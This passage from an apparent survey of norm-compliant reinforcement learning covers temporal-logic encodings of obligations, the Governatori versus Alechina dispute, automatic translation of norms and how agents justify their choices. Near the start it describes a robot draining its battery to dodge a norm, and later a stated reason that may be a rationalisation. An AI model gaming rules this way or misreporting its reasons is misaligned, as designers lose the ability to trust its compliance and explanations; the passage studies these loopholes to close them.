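The test could also miss some tricks. The workshop robot that drains its battery so that *closing* never occurs uses no exception, so no norm is defeated. The thesis leaves open how to handle cooperating agents that each bring about the exception the other needs.

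If the designer has spotted a loophole, a formula with memory can often close it. For the tram, a second violation specification could be

◇(overstay ∧ (¬terminus U speed)),

where *overstay* is true when the tram stays at a stop longer than it needs to. A tram that overstays and then speeds before it reaches the terminus now commits a violation, even if it is late. The methods in the thesis are meant to spare the designer from having to foresee each trick, but the designer still has to identify the goals and exceptions.

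### Can temporal logic express an obligation?

The formula itself may also be wrong, and there is a dispute about whether temporal logic can represent norms at all. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that it may not be suitable. Breaking an ordinary constraint in a specification makes the specification inconsistent, whereas people can break an obligation without any contradiction, and they can sometimes make up for it afterwards. His example is a fictional privacy act with three sections:

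1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information. But the company was never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing excuses that breach.

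Governatori tries writing prohibitions with □ and permissions with ◇. In deontic logic, an act is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. The operators □ and ◇ are related in the same way, which makes them a natural first choice. The act then becomes four formulas:

- If there is no court order, the company never collects personal information, or it does and destroys the information afterwards.
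- order → ◇personal
- □¬personal → □¬medical
- ◇personal → ◇medical

All four formulas are true of the company's conduct, even though the act forbids it. The first is true because the company destroyed the information, the second because there was no court order, the third because the company collected personal information, and the fourth because it collected both kinds.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies with the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". Read literally, the second formula requires a company with a court order to collect the information. They instead use ordinary LTL to sort all possible courses of conduct into three groups:

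- **Fully compliant:** □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- **Weakly compliant:** ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroy) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical)
- **Violating:** ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroy)))

The company's conduct belongs to the third group because it collected medical information without a court order. A designer could penalize this group heavily and the second group lightly. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would also set a deadline for destroying the information. An agent's designer would need to set one too, because otherwise the company could put off destroying the information indefinitely.

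In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni conclude that each side is right about a different question. They prove that no LTL formula can both mean "p is obligatory when q" and be true of exactly the traces that comply. Suppose such a formula existed, and take a trace that complies with the obligation, so that the formula is true of it. The formula's negation means that p is not obligatory when q, which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so this trace complies with it too, and the negation must also be true of the trace, which is a contradiction.

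The proof does not affect compliance specifications such as □(q → p), which only describe the traces that comply. That description is enough for an automaton to determine when to penalise the agent, so the reply by Alechina and colleagues succeeds for training.

But someone has to work out which conduct complies before writing the formula, and the formula does not record that reasoning. Alechina and colleagues replaced "permitted to collect personal information" with "has a court order", which is correct as long as a court order is the only source of permission. If parliament also permitted collection in emergencies, only section 1 of the act would change. Section 3 would need no edit because it refers to the permission. In the formulas, the designer would have to replace *order* with *order ∨ emergency* everywhere, including in the parts about medical information. *Learning Normative Behaviour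 Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld 2024) lists norms that depend on other norms among the things LTL still can't handle well.

The same list includes rules that define one thing as another. If a hospital forbids violating patient privacy, reading a particular file breaks the norm only because another rule counts this as a violation of privacy. An earlier paper by Neufeld gives an example from traffic law. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. A designer can compress all this into one violation specification,

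◇(red ∧ (straight ∨ left ∨ (right ∧ near))),

where *near* means being within one metre of an object. The formula is correct, but a reader could not reconstruct the four rules from it, and a new definition of "unsafe" would require changes in every formula that depends on safety. Neufeld warns that translating such rules by hand invites human error. Governatori's example supports this warning even if his formulas were a poor choice, because each looks reasonable until one tests it on the right case.

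Software can do part of the translation. Neufeld and colleagues write the norms in defeasible deontic logic, which has rules with exceptions, priorities and definitions. A theorem prover checks every possible combination of labels to see whether something obligatory is false, and the resulting LTL formula forbids each combination where it is. With 20 propositions, there are 1,048,576 combinations to check.

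The basic algorithm uses only the labels of states, which do not include the driver's decision to stop, so it marks every red light as a violation. Neufeld and colleagues added a second algorithm for actions. They also had difficulty with obligations that arise from a breach, which their later restraining bolts handle by penalising violations of each norm separately.

The automatic translation covers only norms that the agent can obey or break at a single moment, so it would not produce the formula for the borrowed tool. A designer could use the theorem prover to determine whether a step counts as *unsafe* or *privacy breach*, and the automaton to track what happened when. Each definition would then be in one place, but the designer would still have to write the temporal part by hand.

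### Can the agent justify what it did?

People expect someone who breaks a rule to give a reason, often by citing a more important rule. Scheutz and Little argue in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning agents can't do this, because they never form normative principles that they could reason with, weigh against each other or cite in a justification. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning does not make clear why a policy complies.

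This applies fully to an agent that has learned only from a reward that isn't based on a stated norm. Scheutz and Little distinguish such agents from those with explicit norms, which can point to their norms even when the norms conflict. They class restraining bolts as an explicit-norm approach. Kasenberg and Scheutz also give their agent the LTL formulas it plans with. In all these systems, the formulas remain after training, and the automaton states show which obligations are in force.

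An engineer can also use the automaton to test whether a norm affected a trained agent's choice. Suppose the workshop robot returns the tool at hour seven and the software reports that it did so because it owed the tool. The engineer can change the automaton state to *nothing owed* and leave everything else the same. If the robot then takes the job, the debt was the reason for the return. If it still returns the tool, the stated reason is only a rationalisation. This test is impossible when the norm exists only as part of an undivided reward.

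Explaining how an agent resolved a conflict between norms requires comparing its choice with what else it could have done. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz published a method in 2020 for explaining the decisions of agents that plan with temporal-logic objectives. Asked why it left broken glass on the floor, the vacuum robot could cite the norm against damage to itself and add that vacuuming would have had nearly twice the violation cost of warning the person and leaving the glass. A planner already computes such comparisons. A trained network may provide only one estimate per action that combines task reward and penalties, unless the designer trains a separate estimate for each norm, as in ordered restraining bolts.

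An accurate explanation may not be an acceptable justification. If a job at hour seven is worth 12, the robot takes it and incurs the fine of 10. It could truthfully report that it owed the tool and that the job was worth more than the fine. A person who said this would be admitting to the breach rather than excusing it. The weights also need to be justified, and the robot can't do this because the designer chose them or an algorithm computed them from a ranking.

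Scheutz and Little propose to learn explicit norms from demonstrations instead. If everyone the agent observes takes the same action in a situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats those actions as permitted and all others as forbidden. It then learns its task using only obligatory and permitted actions. In a simulated supermarket, an agent trained this way broke no norms and learned faster than one trained with standard methods. The method assumes that actions always succeed.

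It can also infer norms about sequences, for example that a shopper must have a basket at some point and must later have paid. But Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action everyone takes may just be the most efficient one. An agent that has only seen shoppers take the shortest route to the milk would explain its own route by citing an obligation to go that way, even though nobody holds that norm.
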